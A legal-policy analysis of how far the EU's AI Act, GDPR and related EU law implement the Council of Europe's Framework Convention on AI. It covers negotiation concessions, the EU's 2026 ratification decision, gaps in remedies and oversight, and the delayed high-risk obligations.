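The negotiators argued that the alternative was no treaty. At EuroDIG, a law professor from Graz asked what a binding convention added if states could leave companies to regulate themselves. Fairchild replied that "a half loaf is better than no loaf" and that later protocols could improve the text, and Hernández Ramos agreed. This is a good argument if the concessions brought in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan all signed. But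 a signature binds a country to very little, and Hoxtell thought it highly unlikely that the United States would ratify under President Trump. If it never does, the other Parties will have weakened the treaty largely to bring in the United States, without succeeding.

### EU influence or generality

Comparing the first draft with the final treaty gives some idea of what the Commission achieved.

| Subject | Zero draft, 2022 | What the EU wanted | Final treaty, 2024 |
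|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered | Covered by default | Each Party chooses how to address the risks |
| National security | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| Levels of risk | Extra rules for "significant" and "unacceptable" risk | Rules scaled to risk | Each Party grades risk itself |
| EU law between EU members | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The zero draft included a clause letting EU members apply EU law among themselves before the Commission had a mandate. Among the points compared, the treaty moved towards the AI Act between the zero draft and the final text only on national security, and it moved away from the Act on companies and levels of risk. If the Commission's influence were the main reason the two texts are consistent, the treaty should have moved towards the Act on those two points as well.

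The treaty's generality explains more of its compatibility with the AI Act. The treaty requires states to adjust their measures to the severity of the risk, and the Act does this in detail, so the two can hardly conflict. Even if the treaty had covered national security, it would not have contradicted the Act, which doesn't apply there, though EU governments would have resisted that coverage.

However, the EU helped make the treaty general. Hoxtell found that EU officials expected compliance with the Act to satisfy the treaty, and so felt able to accept a looser text in return for more signatories. The two texts are consistent mainly because the treaty is so general, and partly because of the EU's influence, which lay mainly in what it kept out of the treaty and what it was willing to concede. The argument that the texts agree because the Commission negotiated for the EU is about half right,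 since a treaty this general would have been consistent with almost any AI law the EU might have passed, including a much weaker one.

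## Whether applying the AI Act fulfils the treaty

EU countries can't fully carry out the Convention by applying the AI Act alone, even if the two laws are consistent. The Act gives people weak remedies and has few rules for systems outside its high-risk list. Other EU laws, mainly on data protection, fill most of these gaps, and national courts fill much of the rest. For now the question is partly theoretical, because the Convention isn't in force and the Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

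### From signature to ratification

The EU signed the Convention on 5 September 2024 but still had to conclude it, which means formally deciding to be bound. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) began that process on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament gave its required consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) on 21 April. The EU ratified the Convention in Chișinău on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

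Under the decision, the EU is to carry out the treaty "exclusively through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and other relevant Union acquis, where applicable". The regulation is the AI Act, and "acquis" means the body of existing EU law. The ministers took this rule almost word for word from the Commission's proposal. The decision is easy to confuse with the next text in the EU's Official Journal, L 2026/1081, which contains only the Convention itself.

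Both texts call the AI Act the main law for implementing the treaty, but neither treats it as enough by itself. They name other laws that complement it, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), two directives against discrimination and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The word "exclusively" seems to rule out separate national laws to implement the treaty, but not the use of other EU laws.

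### One Party for 27 countries

Under the decision, the EU becomes a Party without its member states, because the treaty overlaps so heavily with EU law that only the EU has the power to conclude it. The Council of the European Union bases this on a finding that the treaty and the AI Act coincide "to a large extent". That overlap is enough to give the EU exclusive power, but it does not prove that the AI Act does everything the treaty requires.

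The treaty will still bind the member states, like any agreement the EU concludes. If Germany breached the Convention, the Commission could take Germany to the EU's Court of Justice. Japan, if it had ratified, would have to raise the matter with the EU. Such agreements also rank above ordinary EU legislation, so judges should read the AI Act in line with the Convention where the wording allows. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights Charters* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Giovanni Zaccaroni expects judges to do this with the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. If he is right, the treaty will influence how courts apply the Act, but its articles are so general that they will rarely decide a case.

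The EU relations clause, Article 27(2), is suited to cases where member states are Parties too. If France and Germany had both joined, and a French company's hiring software treated German applicants unfairly, the two governments would deal with the matter under EU rules. If the applicants were Swiss and Switzerland had also joined, France would have to apply the treaty in full in its dealings with Switzerland. Zaccaroni sees the clause as protecting the autonomy of EU law, which the Court of Justice insisted on in 2014 when it blocked the EU's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights. But when the EU is a Party and its member states are not, there are no "Parties which are members of the European Union" for the clause to cover.

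That could change depending on how votes are allocated. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state, all cast by the Commission. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so the United Kingdom or Norway, as a Party, could block this. In that case, the Commission is to propose that member states join alongside the EU. In GPPi's December 2025 policy brief *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, Hoxtell had already urged both the EU and its member states to ratify.

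Keeping the EU member states out also makes it harder to bring the treaty into force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so the three must come from the 19 members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Convention enters into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before early 2027.

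### What the EU promised about companies

In its private-sector declaration, the EU commits to applying the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. This is the more demanding of its two options. Norway chose the same option, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

In its declaration, the EU promises more than the AI Act covers. It will keep the promise "through the implementation of" the Act, and other EU law "may also apply". But the Act has no specific duties for most commercial software. The declaration also leaves out the development of AI systems, although the Convention covers a system's whole life. The Act does not apply to a company in the EU that builds AI only for export, so such a company could sell a foreign police force a system that the Act bans in the EU. EU export controls cover some surveillance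 technology, but the decision does not list them among the complementary laws.

### The case that EU law is enough

Hernández Ramos said at a EuroDIG session in June 2024 that the 27 EU countries "don't need to implement this Framework Convention" because the AI Act would do it for them, according to the transcript. He was thinking mainly of private companies, where he saw no problem for EU members. Schneider, who was chairing, wouldn't go that far. He pointed out that governments were struggling to apply the Act along with several other new EU digital laws, but he did not say that the laws themselves fell short.

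A better argument starts from how little the Convention prescribes. Parties may rely on existing law, which according to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) can include general laws on data protection or discrimination, official guidance and court rulings. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it shows what the drafters had in mind. An EU lawyer therefore has to show that each article of the treaty is fulfilled by some rule, in the AI Act or elsewhere, and that stricter rules apply where the danger to people's rights is greater.

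The Commission's own defence is less precise. In its 2025 memorandum, it goes through EU law field by field and finds the Convention "fully consistent" with the aims of each. But a law can share the treaty's aims without delivering what the treaty requires. Looking at particular people and what they could do helps to show whether it does.

### A tenant outside the high-risk list

A letting agency might use a trained model to rank people who apply for flats. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not the choice of private tenants, so the agency has hardly any specific duties under the Act unless the tool amounts to a credit check. The treaty still applies, because such a ranking can interfere with people's rights. The Act's list also omits some of the risky uses that the treaty's drafters gave as examples, such as targeted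 advertising and the automated selection of online content.

A defender can fairly reply that the treaty allows Parties to grade risk, and that EU legislators did so when they drew up the list. But Article 16 requires Parties to keep assessing risks as they arise, and a use left off the list may still be harmful.

The GDPR fills most of this gap. The agency must have a legal ground for using applicants' data, tell them what it does with the data, and assess the risk to them beforehand if that risk is likely to be high. The GDPR also gives applicants some protection against decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case, about a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would probably cover a tenant score that a landlord follows almost automatically.

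Discrimination law has more gaps. Of the two directives that the decision names, the one on race and ethnic origin covers housing, but the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only employment. A tenant-scoring model that marked down disabled applicants could therefore fall outside both directives. Many countries forbid this under their own law, which helps the tenant but is not part of the EU acquis. National rules written specifically for tenant-scoring AI might also conflict with the AI Act's harmonised rules.

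### Elections and courts

Article 5 of the Convention requires measures that "seek to" protect democratic institutions, judicial independence and people's ability to form opinions freely. At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos said that the AI Act's main concern had been fundamental rights rather than democracy or the rule of law. This is hard to reconcile with his view that EU countries don't need to do anything more.

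Bartholin was a little unfair to the Act. Its high-risk list includes systems meant to influence elections or voting behaviour, and systems that help judges research the law and apply it. Its bans on manipulation and its labelling rules for deepfakes also help. But whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A political party's persuasion bot is on the list, while a general chatbot that gives slanted answers about candidates probably isn't, because nobody sells it to influence votes. The makers of the most powerful models must assess risks to society as a whole, though.

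Other EU laws cover most of the rest. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommendation systems, pose to elections and public debate. The European Commission notes that a separate regulation on political advertising requires transparency about the use of AI to spread it. Smaller platforms have lighter duties, which the treaty allows.

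Courts are a harder case. Suppose a justice ministry buys software that learns from past workloads to assign cases to judges, and someone adjusts it so that politically sensitive cases go to friendly judges. The company could argue that assigning cases is an administrative task and so not on the Act's list. The EU's founding treaties require governments to keep their courts independent, and the Court of Justice has ruled against Poland on this ground. But such rulings take years and come after the damage is done.

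On the whole, EU law probably meets Article 5, partly because the article requires little. Fairchild recalled at EuroDIG that the negotiators had few precedents for a binding duty to uphold democracy and "had to go down to basic principles".

### Remedies for the person affected

The AI Act is weakest on remedies. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the regulator about a breach of the Act, but doesn't require the regulator to decide the complainant's case.

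The right to an explanation in Article 86 is more useful. It applies when a company or authority bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It doesn't cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can make further exceptions. The rejected tenant doesn't have this right, because her agency's tool isn't on the list. A passer-by whom a camera system misidentified doesn't have it either if nobody made a decision about him.

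Article 14 of the Convention is broader, since it doesn't depend on a high-risk system or a formal decision.

Here too the GDPR does more for the individual than the AI Act. A data protection authority must tell a complainant within three months how her case is going, and she can go to court if it doesn't. She can also sue the company directly and claim compensation, including for distress. Since nearly every AI decision about a person uses personal data, these rights apply in most of the cases Article 14 is meant to cover. Police use comes under a separate directive with weaker rights of access. The GDPR may also change, since the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, including to the rule on automated decisions.

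Product liability law adds little. The decision cites the 1985 directive on defective products. A footnote in the proposal had cited its 2024 replacement, which clearly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Even the new directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being refused a flat or having a benefit stopped. Zaccaroni also mentioned a planned directive on liability outside contracts, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

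A wrongly accused benefit claimant would still depend mainly on her national courts. EU law requires effective access to a court for anyone whose EU rights are at stake, but leaves most of the procedure to each country. The treaty permits this reliance on national procedure, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "exclusively" in the EU's decision, unless the word means only that governments should not pass their own laws to implement the treaty. On that reading, the remedies are mostly adequate, though the AI Act provides only a small part of them.

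### Who checks the EU

Article 26 of the Convention requires each Party to have an independent and impartial body that oversees compliance with the treaty and has enough powers, expertise and resources to do so. The AI Act requires national regulators to work independently and impartially. For sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, the regulator is normally the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can demand the documents they need. If governments fund these bodies properly, this is a decent system for checking companies and public authorities.

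At EU level it is weaker. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. Under the 2025 proposal, the Commission would also monitor how the EU implements the Convention. It would then be assessing its own work, because it negotiated the treaty, proposed the law that implements it and will represent the EU in the Conference of the Parties.

Under the treaty, oversight bodies must check compliance with the obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so it may be enough for them to check compliance with the AI Act and the GDPR. That argument holds only for what EU law covers, because a regulator that enforces the Act has no power to find that the Act leaves out something the treaty requires. The GDPR's authorities have the strongest guarantees of independence, but their job is limited to personal data. Hoxtell suggests that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency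 build the treaty's principles into its work, which would help, though the agency can only advise.

### The wait until December 2027

When the Commission made its proposal, the AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had taken effect on 27 July. The EU had ratified the treaty ten weeks earlier. The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed and became enforceable on 2 August, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

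| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Treaty articles it helps to carry out |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, such as the one on social scoring | February 2025 | 7, 10 and 16 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 12 and 16 |
| Notice to chatbot users and most labelling duties | August 2026 | 8 and 15 |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as hiring and benefits | December 2027 | 8, 9, 10, 12, 14 and 16 |
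| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | 12 and 16 |

The postponed duties are those that match the treaty most closely. Until December 2027, the Act does not require bias checks, human oversight or notice to applicants when an employer uses a model to reject them. The right to an explanation is probably of no use before then either, since it applies only to high-risk systems. In the meantime, the GDPR is the main law protecting individuals from such decisions, backed by discrimination law and national courts. These all existed before the Convention, so for now the treaty has changed little for people in the EU.

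The delay doesn't put the EU in breach, because a treaty that isn't in force imposes no duty to carry it out. A state or organisation that has ratified a treaty must not defeat its purpose while waiting for others to ratify, but postponing some rules by sixteen months hardly does that. The EU's position would be weaker if the fifth ratification came by the end of August 2027, because the Convention would then take effect before the high-risk duties. The EU would have promised to apply the treaty to companies through a law whose most relevant parts did not yet apply.

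Other Parties could complain, but they would have little leverage. The EU would have up to two years after the treaty took effect to submit its first report, and by the end of that period all the postponed duties should apply to new systems. Older systems may take longer, because the AI Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.
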